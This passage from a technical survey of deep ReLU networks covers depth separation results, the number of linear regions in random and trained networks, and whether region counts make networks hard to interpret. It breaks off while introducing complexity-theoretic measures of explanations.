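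*Size and Depth Separation in Approximating Benign Functions with Neural Networks* (Vardi, Reichman and colleagues, 2021) shows a similar barrier even when the deeper network may have any number of layers. The paper calls a function benign if its steepness is at most polynomial in d and an algorithm can compute it in exponential time, which is a very weak requirement. Proving that polynomial-sized networks of depth 4 cannot approximate some benign function would settle a long-standing problem in complexity theory. Telgarsky's sawtooth avoids the barrier because its steepness is exponential.

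### A separation at every depth

The gap lasted until August 2026, when Safran's *Every Layer Counts* (2026) separated every fixed depth from the next. For every k and every number of inputs d, both at least 2, there is a function and a distribution of inputs with two properties:

- A network of depth k + 1 and width at most C·d^4 computes the function exactly, where C is a constant that does not depend on k or d.
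- Every network of depth k and width at most 2^d/(2d(k − 1)), whatever its weights, has an average squared error of at least 1/24.

The function takes values between 0 and 1. A network that always outputs 1/2 would have a squared error of 1/12, so a depth-k network within the width limit can at best halve that error.

With d = 100 inputs and k = 3, the depth-3 network fails at every width up to about 3 × 10^27, while the depth-4 network needs C × d^4, or C × 10^8, where C is a constant. The advantage appears only with enough inputs. With d = 20 and k = 2, the depth-3 limit is 26,214 and d^4 is 160,000, so the theorem shows no saving unless C is small.

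The proof builds the functions one layer at a time, starting with depth 1. A depth-1 network has no hidden layers, so it can compute only an affine function. The target is a single tent along the first coordinate, on the cube where every coordinate lies between −1 and 1. The best affine approximation is the constant 1/2, with a squared error of 1/12.

Each further step puts a shrunken copy of the previous function near each of the 2^d corners of a cube. This takes only one more hidden layer, of width about d^4, which maps every small copy onto the same full-sized cube, much like the folding in the region-counting proofs. The previous network then processes the result.

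Safran shifts the centres of the copies slightly off the corners and makes the copies so small that no flat boundary can touch more than d of them. If the copies were centred exactly at the corners, one flat boundary could cut half of them. In three dimensions, for example, a plane can pass through four of a cube's eight corners.

Suppose a network has one layer too few and w units in its first hidden layer. Each unit switches along one flat boundary, so together the boundaries cut at most w × d of the 2^d copies. With 20 inputs and 1,000 units, that is at most 20,000 of 1,048,576 copies, or about 2 per cent. No first-layer unit switches within any of the remaining copies, so the first layer is affine on each of them and can be merged into the next. This leaves a network with one layer fewer to approximate the previous function there.

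Repeating the argument removes the hidden layers one by one, until only an affine function remains to approximate a single tent. Each step gives up the few copies that the boundaries cut, so the error is at least

(1/12) × (1 − wd/2^d)^(k−1).

The limit on the width keeps this at 1/24 or more.

To keep every flat boundary away from all but d copies, the proof shrinks the copies at each step by a factor of 2 to the power of a constant times d³, which makes the function extremely steep. Safran stretches the input so that the slope never exceeds 1, but this moves all the data exponentially far from the origin. With 100 inputs and k = 2, that distance is 2 to the power of a constant times a million. Double-precision numbers only go up to about 2^1024, so a computer could not store such an input in that format unless the constant is tiny.

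The exponential distance also lets the theorem avoid the barrier. Vardi and Shamir assume that almost all of the data lies within a polynomial distance of the origin, and none of Safran's does once d is large. The theorem therefore has no known consequences for threshold circuits. It is still unknown whether a similar hierarchy exists for data at ordinary distances and functions of ordinary steepness. Safran suggests first trying to separate depth 4 from depth 3, because that separation would not imply any major new result about circuits.

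### Computing a function exactly

If the network must match the function at every point, neither the distribution nor the accuracy matters. The standard test case is the maximum of d numbers. Two numbers need only one hidden layer, since max(a, b) = b + max(0, a − b). For more numbers, a network can compare pairs in each layer and pass the larger number of each pair to the next, which takes two hidden layers for four numbers and three for eight.

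A network with one hidden layer cannot compute the maximum of three numbers, however wide it is. For example, the graph of max(0, x, y) has three creases that start at the origin and run outward in different directions. Each hidden unit makes a crease along a complete straight line, and the change of slope across that line is the same everywhere along it. Adding units together can therefore change or remove a crease only along its whole line, so it cannot produce one that stops at the origin.

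Hertrich and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that networks with two hidden layers could not compute the maximum of five numbers. Bakaev and colleagues disproved this with an explicit construction. Safran reports that Rueß and colleagues have since shown that two hidden layers can compute the maximum of up to ten numbers, and every continuous piecewise-linear function of up to nine inputs. It is not known whether two hidden layers can compute the maximum of eleven numbers.

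It is also not known whether two hidden layers can represent every continuous piecewise-linear function of any number of inputs. If they can, then depth-3 ReLU networks can compute every function that deeper ones can, and further depth only makes the network smaller.

Safran proved that this reduction in size can be exponential even without an exponential scale. The function takes d inputs between −1 and 1, and its slope is at most 2√d. A depth-4 network of polynomial width can compute it, but a depth-3 network needs at least 2^(d−1)/d units in its first layer, or almost 18 million for 30 inputs. Near each of 2^(d−1) points, the function behaves like the maximum of three numbers. A first-layer unit's boundary must pass through each point, because otherwise the first layer would be affine nearby and the one remaining hidden layer would have to compute that maximum, which a single hidden layer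 cannot do. Safran positions the points so that no boundary contains more than d of them. The theorem applies only to exact computation, so a much narrower depth-3 network might still approximate the function closely.

Grillo and Montúfar have studied how often a function needs the depth of the network that computes it. Safran reports their 2026 finding that, for a whole range of the network's weight settings and not just isolated ones, no shallower network with generic weights (weights without special coincidences) computes the same function, however wide it is. A shallower network with specially chosen weights may still compute it, so the result is not a depth separation.

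### Whether depth can replace width

A narrow deep network can compute exactly the same function as a wide shallow one with a modest increase in the number of units. Suppose the shallow network has d inputs and one hidden layer. The deep network can compute the units of that hidden layer one at a time, one per layer. In each layer, 2d units carry the inputs forward unchanged, two for each input because a ReLU passes on only positive values. Two more units hold the running total of the output, and one computes the next unit of the shallow network. A shallow network with 10 inputs and 1,000 hidden units thus becomes a deep network with 1,000 layers of 23 units, which is 23 times as many units.

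This method does not work as it stands when the wide network has several layers, because the narrow network cannot store all the outputs of a wide layer. Lu and colleagues asked in 2017 whether imitating wide networks could require an exponential increase in size. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir showed in 2022 that it does not, because a network whose width is proportional to the number of inputs can approximate any given ReLU network with a number of parameters larger by only about a linear factor.

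Replacing width with depth therefore requires a relatively small increase in size, while replacing depth with width can require exponentially many units. This is consistent with the finding of Serra and colleagues that a single wide layer can have more linear regions than a deep network when there are many inputs, because they compared networks with the same number of units, whereas the narrow network here may use more.

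### Whether training can find these functions

All of these proofs concern the best possible weights. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz objected in 2019 that gradient descent, the standard training method, may be unable to find them. They studied data with a fractal structure, in which coarse shapes contain finer and finer detail. Only deep networks can represent such data efficiently. But when most of the data depended on the finest detail, gradient-based training was likely to fail, even with a deep network. For some distributions, they proved that success depends on whether a shallower network can approximate the data well, and they conjectured that this is true in general.

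The sawtooth shows how this can happen. Gradient descent adjusts the weights according to how each small change would affect the error. While the network's output varies slowly, the target's rapid ups and downs nearly cancel out when averaged over the inputs, so the adjustments contain almost no information about where the teeth are. Vardi and colleagues likewise say that very steep functions are usually harder to learn with gradient-based methods.

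The weights also have to be close to right in every layer at once. *Depth-Width Trade-offs for ReLU Networks via Sharkovsky's Theorem* (2019) notes that slight changes to the weights of a network that repeats a map can greatly change its behaviour. If every tent in the ten-layer network reaches only half its height, each layer after the first leaves its input unchanged, and the network's output has two pieces instead of 1,024.

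Malach, Shalev-Shwartz and two colleagues strengthened the objection in 2021 by proving that, under certain conditions, gradient descent can train a deep network to learn a function only if a shallow network can approximate it at least slightly better than a trivial guess. The functions in Safran's hierarchy may well fail this test, because when the number of inputs is large, a depth-k network of polynomial width approximates them hardly better than the constant 1/2 does. Safran does not claim that training would find the deeper network.

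One reply is that separations do not need such extreme functions. Safran and Lee proved in 2022 that gradient descent can train a network with two layers of nonlinear units to tell whether a point lies inside a ball. For some data distributions, a network with only one such layer cannot exceed a limited accuracy on this task unless it is exponentially large. Depth therefore has a provable benefit that training can achieve, although the example adds only one layer and a shallow network can already roughly approximate the function.

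## Counts of linear regions in random and trained networks

The networks with the most linear regions have hand-chosen weights. Training starts from random weights, so the relevant number for real networks is how many regions random weights typically produce. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, found that this number is far below the maximum and depends mainly on the total number of units rather than the number of layers.

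### Why random weights give few regions

In a network with one input, every boundary between regions is a point where the weighted sum of some unit's inputs crosses that unit's threshold, which is the negative of its bias. The number of regions is therefore at most one more than the number of crossings.

In a deep network, the earlier layers may turn that sum into a zigzag. Suppose it has 1,024 equally wide pieces between x = 0 and x = 1, with slopes alternating between 1 and −1. Each piece is 1/1024 wide, so the zigzag rises and falls by 1/1024. A threshold within that band produces 1,024 crossings. But if the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, it lands in the band with probability 1/1024, so the average number of crossings is one, the same as for a straight line from 0 to 1.

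On average, a zigzag can cross a later unit's threshold many times only if the zigzag is steep or the threshold is in the right place. The tent network meets both conditions because its slopes double with every layer and its thresholds are exactly where the next fold must occur. When Hanin and Rolnick added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a sawtooth network, the number of pieces fell sharply.

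Hanin and Rolnick's formal version of this argument assumes that the weights and biases come from continuous probability distributions, and that each bias is still random given all the other parameters. The average number of regions along a line segment is then at most proportional to the segment's length times the number of units. The constant depends on the gradients (how fast a unit's sum changes as the input moves) and on how tightly the biases cluster around particular values. For ReLU networks with standard initial weights, they also proved a lower bound proportional to the number of units.

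Standard initialization draws each weight with a mean of 0 and a variance of 2 divided by the unit's number of inputs, which keeps signals in a ReLU network from growing or shrinking on average. The limit on the gradients then grows exponentially with the sum of 1/width over all layers, which is 0.1 for ten layers of 100 units and 10 for 100 layers of ten units. Depth can therefore still matter in very narrow networks, although these are also numerically unstable and hard to train.

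### Several inputs

Hanin and Rolnick's second paper of 2019, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, extends the result to networks with several inputs. For n₀ inputs and N units, with N at least n₀, the average number of activation patterns per unit of volume in a large enough cube of inputs is at most

(TN)^n₀ / n₀!

where T is a constant that depends on the same limits on gradients and biases. A network never has more linear regions than activation patterns in use, so the bound covers both. The number of layers does not appear in it.

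The theorem counts regions per unit of volume. For the whole input space, the paper's heuristic argument and experiments suggest an average of about N^n₀/n₀! regions. For the earlier example of 24 units in three layers of eight, with two inputs, the average would be about 24²/2 = 288. A single layer of 24 units has 301 regions for almost any weights, so the random deep network has about as many as the shallow one. With suitably chosen weights, the same deep network can have at least 9,472 regions.

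The heuristic applies to one region left by the earlier layers. Inside it, each unit of the next layer switches on or off at a flat boundary with a random direction and position. Under standard initialization, the gradients have the same average size in every layer, so a unit in the tenth layer should add about as many regions as one in the first. Depth may still affect how much the count varies between random initializations, because it varies for a deep network but not for a single layer.

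Even so, the average number of regions can be enormous. If a network has N units and at least N inputs, the bound becomes 2^N per unit of volume, which allows every on-off combination of the units. For example, images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels each. For a network with 784 inputs and 192 units, the bound allows 2^192 patterns, or about 6 × 10^57. But depth typically gives no advantage in the number of regions over a shallow network with the same number of units.

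Goujon and colleagues generalized the average-case result to any piecewise-linear activation function. Under similar assumptions about random weights, the expected density of regions along a one-dimensional path is at most proportional to the product of depth, width and the number of linear pieces in the activation function. Doubling the depth raises this bound by the same factor as doubling the width, whereas their bound on the maximum number of regions grows exponentially with depth.

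### Exponential growth with large weights

An earlier study of random networks, *On the expressive power of deep neural networks* (Raghu, Poole and colleagues, 2016), seems to contradict this. It measured how the length of a path through the input space, such as a circle passing through two inputs, changes as each layer maps the path into the space of that layer's outputs. Most of its results concern hard-tanh units, which pass on values between −1 and 1 unchanged and clip anything outside that range.

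Their weights have a standard deviation of σ/√k, where k is the width and σ sets the scale. Without biases, they proved that the average length of the path grows with every layer by a factor of at least about

√(σk / (σ + k)).

For a width of 100 and σ = 4, the factor is 1.96, so ten layers make the path about 840 times as long. For σ = 1, the factor is just below 1. They also proved an upper bound that grows like σ to the power of the depth, which rules out exponential growth when σ is 1 or less. In their experiments, the number of times a unit's output changed sign along the path was proportional to the path's length.

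The two results are compatible because they concern weights of different sizes. A longer path crosses more thresholds, just as a steeper zigzag does. Large weights make the gradients grow exponentially with depth, which also increases the constant T in Hanin and Rolnick's bound. The bound is independent of depth only while the gradients stay moderate, which standard initialization ensures in networks that are wide enough for their depth.

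In ReLU networks, larger weights may also move regions around more than they add new ones. Multiplying every bias by the same factor rescales the whole pattern of regions without changing their total. Multiplying every weight by c has the same effect on the pattern as dividing the first layer's biases by c, the second layer's by c², and so on. Hanin and Rolnick conjectured that scaling the weights also roughly preserves the total, though it can change the density of regions in particular parts of the input space. They tested several weight scales and found only a weak effect on the total, both before and during training.

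Raghu and colleagues also found that training makes their measures less sensitive to depth. A network that starts with large weights may therefore lose some of its initial advantage from depth during training.

### Counts during training

The theorems don't rule out gradients growing during training, so Hanin and Rolnick ran experiments. They trained small fully connected networks on MNIST to a test accuracy of 95 to 98 per cent, and counted the regions along lines through the origin and a training image. They got exact counts by adding the layers one at a time and working out how each layer splits the existing pieces. Before training, the average was very close to one region per unit. During training it fell slightly, then rose, but stayed within a small factor of its initial value over 20 passes through the data.

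They found the same pattern on planes through the origin and two training images, where the count began near N²/2, dipped and then recovered. To count the regions on a plane, they added one unit at a time and checked the sign of its sum at every corner of each existing region. If the signs differ, the unit's boundary cuts the region in two.

Recognizing digits might not require many regions, so Hanin and Rolnick trained networks on tasks for which more regions should help. In one, they replaced some of the MNIST labels with random ones, which a network can only memorize. A network with three layers of 32 units, 96 in all, still had roughly 96 regions along a line, and only slightly more when more of the labels were random.

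In another task, a network with the same hidden layers had to memorize random labels, 0 or 1, for random points in a plane. Before training, such a network is expected to have 96²/2 = 4,608 regions. With weights chosen according to Montúfar and colleagues' construction, it has at least 34 million. The number rose during training, and rose further when there was more to memorize, but it never exceeded a small multiple of its initial value. On the hardest version of the task, the network failed to learn and the increase disappeared. Changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, did not produce many more regions.

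Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test in *Expressivity Saturation*, with the same three layers of 32 units. They varied the number of randomly labelled points and listed every region in the square where both inputs lie between −1 and 1.

| Points to memorize | Regions before training | Regions after 50,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,151 | 2,436 |
| 500 | 1,151 | 4,229 |
| 1,000 | 1,153 | 3,152 |
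| 2,000 | 1,154 | 1,925 |
| 5,000 | 1,151 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 1,152 | 41 |

A harder task produced more regions only up to a point. With 10,000 points, the network failed to form a useful boundary between the two labels and lost nearly all of its regions. The initial counts vary unusually little between random starts for a deep network, so the exact figures need independent confirmation. The overall pattern matches what Hanin and Rolnick saw when their network failed to learn.

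Qi and colleagues also trained networks on one-input functions with a known number of linear pieces. In theory, a network with three hidden layers needs at least two units to represent a function with four pieces and at least five for one with 16, though the true minimums may be higher. The smallest trained networks that learned these functions to within 0.02 had 108 and 144 units, respectively. No network of up to 192 units succeeded with 24 pieces. This is direct evidence that training can fail to find functions well within a network's capacity.

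These experiments all used small networks and simple data. They support the view that training does not produce the exponentially many regions that depth allows, but they do not prove it for every task, architecture or training method.

### How regions move

The total number of regions can stay stable while their locations change greatly. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (2024), Humayun and colleagues studied such changes during grokking, when a network starts to perform well on new data long after it has almost eliminated its errors on the training data. They tracked grokking using local complexity, a measure of how many unit boundaries cut through a small neighbourhood of a given input.

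Humayun and colleagues measured local complexity on MNIST around 1,000 training images and 10,000 test and random points. It rose at first, then fell late in training as the boundaries between linear regions moved away from the data and gathered near the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes from one class to another. They call this movement "region migration". The function became smoother around the training examples and more intricate between the classes.

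Extra depth made the peak in local complexity less sharp, and local complexity around the training data then tended to fall more sharply in deeper networks. If a high density of regions made decisions hard to explain, decisions about the training images would have become easier to explain late in training, even in the deeper networks.

*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) offers a partial explanation. Early in training, the weights may stay close to their initial values, and the paper shows that local complexity then changes little in shallow networks. Later, weight decay, which penalizes large weights, becomes important, and under further assumptions it puts a limit on local complexity. In the paper's experiments, networks with stronger weight decay typically had lower local complexity. The link to grokking is heuristic because it relies on an account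 of the two phases from other work.

### How far exact counts have reached

*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* proves that counting a network's linear regions exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to problems such as Boolean satisfiability. With two or more hidden layers, even approximating the number is NP-hard under most definitions of a region. Researchers do not expect to find an efficient algorithm that works for every network, though trained networks may have few enough regions to make counting easier.

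Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, counted every region of small trained networks. Their program starts from one region, tests which unit boundaries form its sides, crosses each side into the neighbouring region, and continues until it finds no new regions. They trained the networks to tell apart three clusters of random points.

The table shows their average counts for networks with layers of 16 units. Next to each count, it shows the number of regions that a single layer with the same total number of units would have, according to the arrangement formula.

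| Hidden layers of 16 | Four inputs, counted | Four inputs, single layer | Five inputs, counted | Five inputs, single layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,517 | 2,517 | 6,885 | 6,885 |
| 2 | 42,243 | 41,449 | 269,000 | 242,825 |
| 3 | 223,000 | 213,053 | 1.78 million | 1.93 million |
| 4 | 624,000 | 679,121 | 5.03 million | 8.30 million |

The trained deep networks have roughly as many regions as shallow ones with the same number of units, and the deepest have fewer. With suitably chosen weights, a network with four inputs and four layers could have at least 42 billion regions. Hanin and Rolnick had checked their prediction along lines and planes, and these counts support it across the whole input space for networks with four and five inputs.

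The largest of these networks has only 64 units. For networks of 128 units with eight or ten inputs, Gaines and Bi stopped the search after 8 million regions because a complete count was intractable. In the ten-input case, they examined only the last two hidden layers of an image classifier and treated the ten values entering those layers as the inputs.

*Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* (2025) gives an algorithm that finds all regions when some connections bypass layers. Wei, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *AffineLens*, list every region within a bounded part of the input space, and their method also handles convolutions and pooling. An earlier program, SplineCam, computes the regions on two-dimensional slices of the input space. This makes it possible to analyze larger networks, but a plane through a 784-dimensional space crosses only a tiny share of the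 regions.

### Smooth units and attention

Transformers usually have smooth activation functions, which leave no linear pieces to count. One can approximate a smooth curve with straight segments, but the number of segments depends on the accuracy required as well as on the curve. Between x = 0 and x = 1, five equal segments that join points on the curve y = x² stay within 0.01 of it, while staying within 0.0001 takes fifty.

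Attention would prevent a transformer from being piecewise linear even if it used ReLU units. Attention mixes tokens in proportions that depend smoothly on those same tokens, so it multiplies one function of the input by another, and the result is curved. Mixing in fixed proportions is linear, so researchers could get a piecewise-linear model by freezing the proportions, and any other smooth step, at their values for one text. But the regions would be those of the frozen model, and could be misleading about how the original model responds when the text changes. Gaines and Bi also caution that their results have no immediate implications for networks whose activation functions are not piecewise linear.

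The reasoning behind the average-case results may carry over to smooth activations better than the counts do. A smooth unit still has a level at which it goes from mostly off to mostly on, and how often its input crosses that level along a path depends on how steep and how well coordinated the earlier layers are. This suggests that gradient size matters more than the number of layers alone, although it is not a theorem about transformers. The path-length measure of Raghu and colleagues also does not depend on linear pieces, and they report that their hard-tanh results extend to smooth tanh with some extra technical steps.

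Another substitute is the linear mapping number, which *Deep Neural Networks Training Efficiency* (2026) describes as a generalization of linear regions to any activation function. *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) gives its formula as 2^S, where S is the entropy of a set of shares:

S = −Σ λᵢ log₂ λᵢ.

Four equal shares give a linear mapping number of 4. One share of 97 per cent and three of 1 per cent give about 1.2, because the small shares add little. In simple examples, the linear mapping number equals the number of distinct linear regions. During grokking it behaves like local complexity, and keeps falling after training error levels off.

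## Whether many linear regions make a network hard to explain

Written out in full, the argument from linear regions to opacity runs as follows:

1. A deep network can have exponentially more linear regions than a shallow one of similar size.
2. Deep networks do have that many after training.
3. Each region needs its own explanation.
4. So the explanation of a trained deep network grows exponentially with its depth.

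The theorems support the first premise. The second is doubtful, because small trained deep networks had about as many regions as shallow ones with the same number of units. This weakens the case against depth in particular, but the number of regions is still a worry because the totals are huge. The largest network whose regions Gaines and Bi counted in full has only 64 units but about five million regions. Nobody could explain it if each region needed its own explanation.

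### An exact formula for each region

There is good reason to think that each region needs its own explanation, because the exact formula usually changes at the boundary between regions. A complete list of regions and formulas would describe the network fully, but at ten seconds per formula, a list for five million regions would take more than a year and a half of continuous reading.

Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) built such lists with OpenBox, a method described in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*. OpenBox computes formulas only for the regions that contain training examples. It also uses a region's boundaries to explain why an example belongs there, which the formula alone does not show.

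Their networks were tiny. One with 22 hidden units, trained on points in a plane, used 266 of about 4.2 million possible activation patterns. Two others, with ten hidden units each, classified small greyscale pictures of clothing. The one that distinguished ankle boots from bags used 78 of 1,024 possible patterns, and the one that distinguished coats from pullovers used 23.

The formulas reproduced the networks' predictions exactly, unlike LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model to a network's outputs on altered copies of an input. For about half of the pictures tested, the picture and its nearest neighbour lay in the same region, so OpenBox gave both the same explanation.

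Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, took the same approach to somewhat larger networks. One had four hidden layers of 40 units and learned to predict a yes-or-no outcome from 35 facts about a borrower. Training used about 7,900 of the data set's 9,871 cases. The network applied 7,423 different formulas to these, almost one per case, so most of the formulas explain one borrower's decision exactly but don't help explain the others. In 98.2 per cent of the regions there was either a single case or only one outcome.

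Yet most of the formulas were redundant. Sudjianto and colleagues merged neighbouring regions with similar coefficients and fitted a new linear model to the data in each merged group. For the credit data, only one group remained, so a single logistic regression (the standard linear model for yes-or-no outcomes) could replace all 7,423 formulas. Over 100 repetitions, the merged models had 1.55 groups on average and predicted new cases slightly better than the networks, with an average AUC of 0.805 against 0.800 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

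In a second case, a network with two layers of five units each predicted defaults on home loans. Its 62 regions were merged into three, which roughly matched borrowers of high, medium and low credit quality. The AUC again rose slightly, from 0.832 to 0.839.

Merging sometimes lowers accuracy. When the task was to separate two concentric circles of points, it reduced the average AUC from 0.917 to 0.872. The merged model also replaces the network, and the two may disagree about individual borrowers. So although the credit result shows that a network can have thousands of regions when the pattern in its data is simple, it does not prove that the network follows a simple rule.

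### Networks rewritten as decision trees

It is hard to find the right region in an unordered list. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) arranges the regions as a decision tree instead. Each unit becomes a test of whether its weighted sum is positive, and the results lead along one path to a leaf that holds a linear formula.

Aytekin's first example is a network with four hidden units, trained to compute y = x² for inputs between −2.5 and 2.5. Four yes-or-no tests give 16 leaves, but many of them are impossible to reach. For instance, no input can be below −1.16 and also above 0.32. After pruning, five leaves remain:

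| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| x below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00x − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| x above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

At this size, the region-by-region account works very well. A reader can see from it that the network has not learned the symmetry of x², because its lowest point is at 0.11 rather than 0. The last line also shows that at x = 10, outside the training range, the network outputs about 32, when the right answer is 100.

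The method quickly becomes impractical as networks grow. Aytekin calculates that a first layer of 64 units alone produces 2^64 branches, which is intractable. Pruning would remove nearly all of them if the network had one input, but perhaps none if it had hundreds. The tree can also have more parameters than the network. In a second example, which separates two half-moons of points, the network has 15 parameters and its pruned tree has 39. With a smooth activation function, even one unit would need infinitely many branches.

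Later work has made the conversion faster and more general. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact algorithm that also covers convolutional and recurrent networks, though they expect it may still scale badly to image tasks. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) deals with networks that control machines, and *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks* (2025) builds a tree for a given set of a network's decisions.

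Even a fast method can produce a tree that is hard to read. In an ordinary decision tree, each test concerns one fact, such as whether a borrower has missed a payment. In a tree made from a network, each test is a weighted sum of many inputs, and Monke and colleagues concede that such trees may be too complex to understand. They therefore use the tree to calculate how much each input matters for one decision, for a part of the input space or for the whole data set. The calculation is exact, but it gives the reader only a ranking of inputs, without the rule that combines them.

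### Groups of neighbouring regions

Neighbouring regions usually have much in common. Crossing a boundary switches one unit, and unless that unit has unusually large weights, the formula changes only a little. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, therefore propose to explain groups of nearby regions instead of single ones. (A polytope is a shape with flat sides, such as a linear region.)

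"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" studied much larger networks than the ones above, the image classifier InceptionV1 and the language model GPT-2 small. A clustering algorithm grouped similar activations from inside these networks, and most groups had one recognisable meaning, such as a type of animal or strings of DNA letters. For GPT-2 small, clustering only the on-off patterns, without the sizes of the activations, also produced meaningful groups.

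If regions follow meaning, boundaries should be denser between pictures of different things than between pictures of the same thing. Black and colleagues found this in the trained image classifier but not in an untrained copy. The difference was small but statistically clear, and it grew towards the output. When they scaled up the activations for a picture, the network's answer should also have changed where the boundaries were dense, but it often changed where they were sparse.

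They found directions in the activations that mostly kept one meaning across many regions. A single explanation could therefore cover all of those regions, which counts directly against the claim that every region needs its own. The evidence is informal, because they assigned the meanings by looking at examples.

Black and colleagues are unsure whether the approach's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Clustering puts each input in exactly one group, so pictures of a dog on a beach would need their own group rather than a combination of "dog" and "beach". They did not find a way to break regions down into features that people can understand separately. *Clustering-Based Interpretation of Deep ReLU Network* (2021) also groups the data by how the network divides them, and calculates which input variables matter within each group.

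### Many regions and a short rule

All these methods start from the regions and then try to reduce their number, but some functions can be explained without starting there. The ten-layer tent network has 1,024 linear pieces between 0 and 1, and its whole function is the tent map applied ten times, which anyone can work out by hand. An input of 0.3 becomes 0.6, then 0.8, then 0.4, and then alternates between 0.8 and 0.4, ending at 0.8.

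The region-by-region account gives the same answer in a less useful form. The input 0.3 lies on the 308th piece, where the formula is 308 − 1024x, so the output is again 308 − 307.2 = 0.8. This formula is exact, but it applies only to an interval about a thousandth wide and doesn't show the zigzag around it. Adding an eleventh layer would double the number of formulas in the list, but the instruction would only change from "ten times" to "eleven times".

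A network with many linear regions can be easy to explain even when the pieces are not copies of each other. For example, a single hidden layer of 60 units can compute the sum of the absolute values of 30 numbers, |x₁| + |x₂| + … + |x₃₀|, using two units for each number. This function has more than a billion regions, one for every combination of plus and minus signs, and no two have the same formula, but the rule for computing it is still to ignore the minus signs and add.

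Not every function has such a rule. An arbitrary zigzag with as many pieces as the tent network's function may have no description shorter than a list of its pieces. The two functions have the same number of regions, so that number can't explain why one is easy to explain and the other hard.

Conversely, a function with one region can be hard to explain if it has very many inputs, which is Lipton's objection to linear models. Chu and colleagues found this with pictures of only 784 pixels, where the formulas from their ordinary networks had "cluttered decision features that may be hard to understand".

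They then retrained the networks under constraints that forbid negative weights and push many weights to zero. For coats and pullovers, the number of regions barely changed, from 23 to 18, and accuracy on new pictures stayed at about 87 per cent. But the weights now clearly picked out the collar and front of a coat and the shoulders of a pullover. For boots and bags, the number of regions fell from 78 to 3, so the constraints changed both the number of regions and how easy the weights were to understand. The researchers judged from the images that the new weights are easier to understand, but they did not test this on other people.

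### Depth as a shorter description

The credit network of Sudjianto and colleagues has 6,401 weights and biases. Each of its 7,423 local formulas has 36 numbers, one for each fact about the borrower plus a constant. The full list of formulas therefore contains 267,228 numbers, about 42 times as many as the network, even though the list leaves out every region that contains no training data.

The list of formulas is longer because it repeats weights that the layers store only once. A first-layer unit's weights enter into the formula of every region where that unit is on and affects the output. *Locally Constant Networks*, by Jaakkola and Lee, describes an extreme case in which M units are enough to represent a decision tree with 2^M leaves, so thirty units can replace a tree with about a billion leaves.

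This suggests that the depth separations also show how depth can make a function easier to explain. Each separation proves that, for a certain function, the layered description is short and every description with fewer layers is far longer. Anyone who wanted to describe the ten-layer tent network's sawtooth exactly would choose its ten small layers over a single huge one. People usually infer instead that deep networks must be harder to explain because they can do more. In the argument that many regions make a network opaque, the exponential growth comes from flattening the network before trying to read it.

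If training rarely finds functions with exponentially many regions, it also rarely finds functions like the sawtooth, for which depth most reduces the number of units needed. The evidence from real networks therefore weakens both the claim that depth lengthens explanations and the claim that it shortens them.

The other reason is that a short description can be hard to understand. A compressed file is shorter than the text it encodes, but a person can't read it. The credit network's weights are also much shorter than the list of formulas, but they do little to help a person explain why the network turned down a borrower.

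### What the number of regions does affect

The number of regions matters most for methods that must go through every region, such as listing them all or checking each one to verify that a controller never gives a dangerous command. More regions mean more work for these methods, and exponentially many make the work infeasible.

Even here, a proof that works layer by layer can be much shorter. Proving region by region that the ten-layer tent network never outputs more than 1 for inputs between 0 and 1 takes 1,024 checks. But the tent map turns any number between 0 and 1 into another number between 0 and 1, so checking one layer proves the claim for any number of layers. This shortcut depends on finding a property that every layer preserves, and a trained network may not have a convenient one.

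The density of regions also determines how widely an exact explanation of one decision applies. Where regions are small, a borrower whose income rises slightly may fall under a different formula. This hardly matters if the neighbouring formulas are similar, so how much the formula changes across nearby boundaries matters more than the number of boundaries.

None of this shows whether people can follow the layer-by-layer explanation. The tent network is easy to follow because every layer performs the same easily described operation. A middle layer of the credit network has 1,640 weights and biases, which combine 40 numbers into 40 others. The layer may compute something a person could name, such as an estimate of how much debt a borrower can carry, or it may produce 40 mixtures with no familiar meaning. The network could have the same number of regions in either case.

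## Proofs about how hard explanations are to compute

Another way to judge how hard a network is to explain is to measure how much computation it takes to find an explanation. If a lender's network rejects a borrower, a computer could search for the fewest facts that would have to change for the network to approve the loan. The result may be short and easy to read even if the network's layers compute nothing familiar. But the search could take anywhere from seconds to longer than anyone can wait, and one theorem links its difficulty to the network's depth.

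### Three questions about one decision

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) treats a model as a Boolean function, which takes a list of zeros and ones, called features, and outputs a zero or a one. Suppose a lender records whether an applicant has a steady income, savings and a guarantor, and its model approves anyone who has a steady income and at least one of the other two. For an applicant with a steady income and savings but no guarantor, the input is (1, 1, 0) and the model outputs 1.

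The smallest change is the minimum number of features that must flip to reverse the decision. For this applicant it is one, because losing either the income or the savings leads to a refusal. For an applicant with none of the three, it is two.

A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values determine the decision, whatever values the other features have. The applicant's smallest sufficient reason has two features, income and savings. Income alone is not sufficient, because an applicant with an income and nothing else is refused.

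Counting completions means fixing some features and counting how many ways of filling in the rest lead to approval. If only the income is fixed at 1, the other two features can be filled in four ways, and three of them lead to approval.

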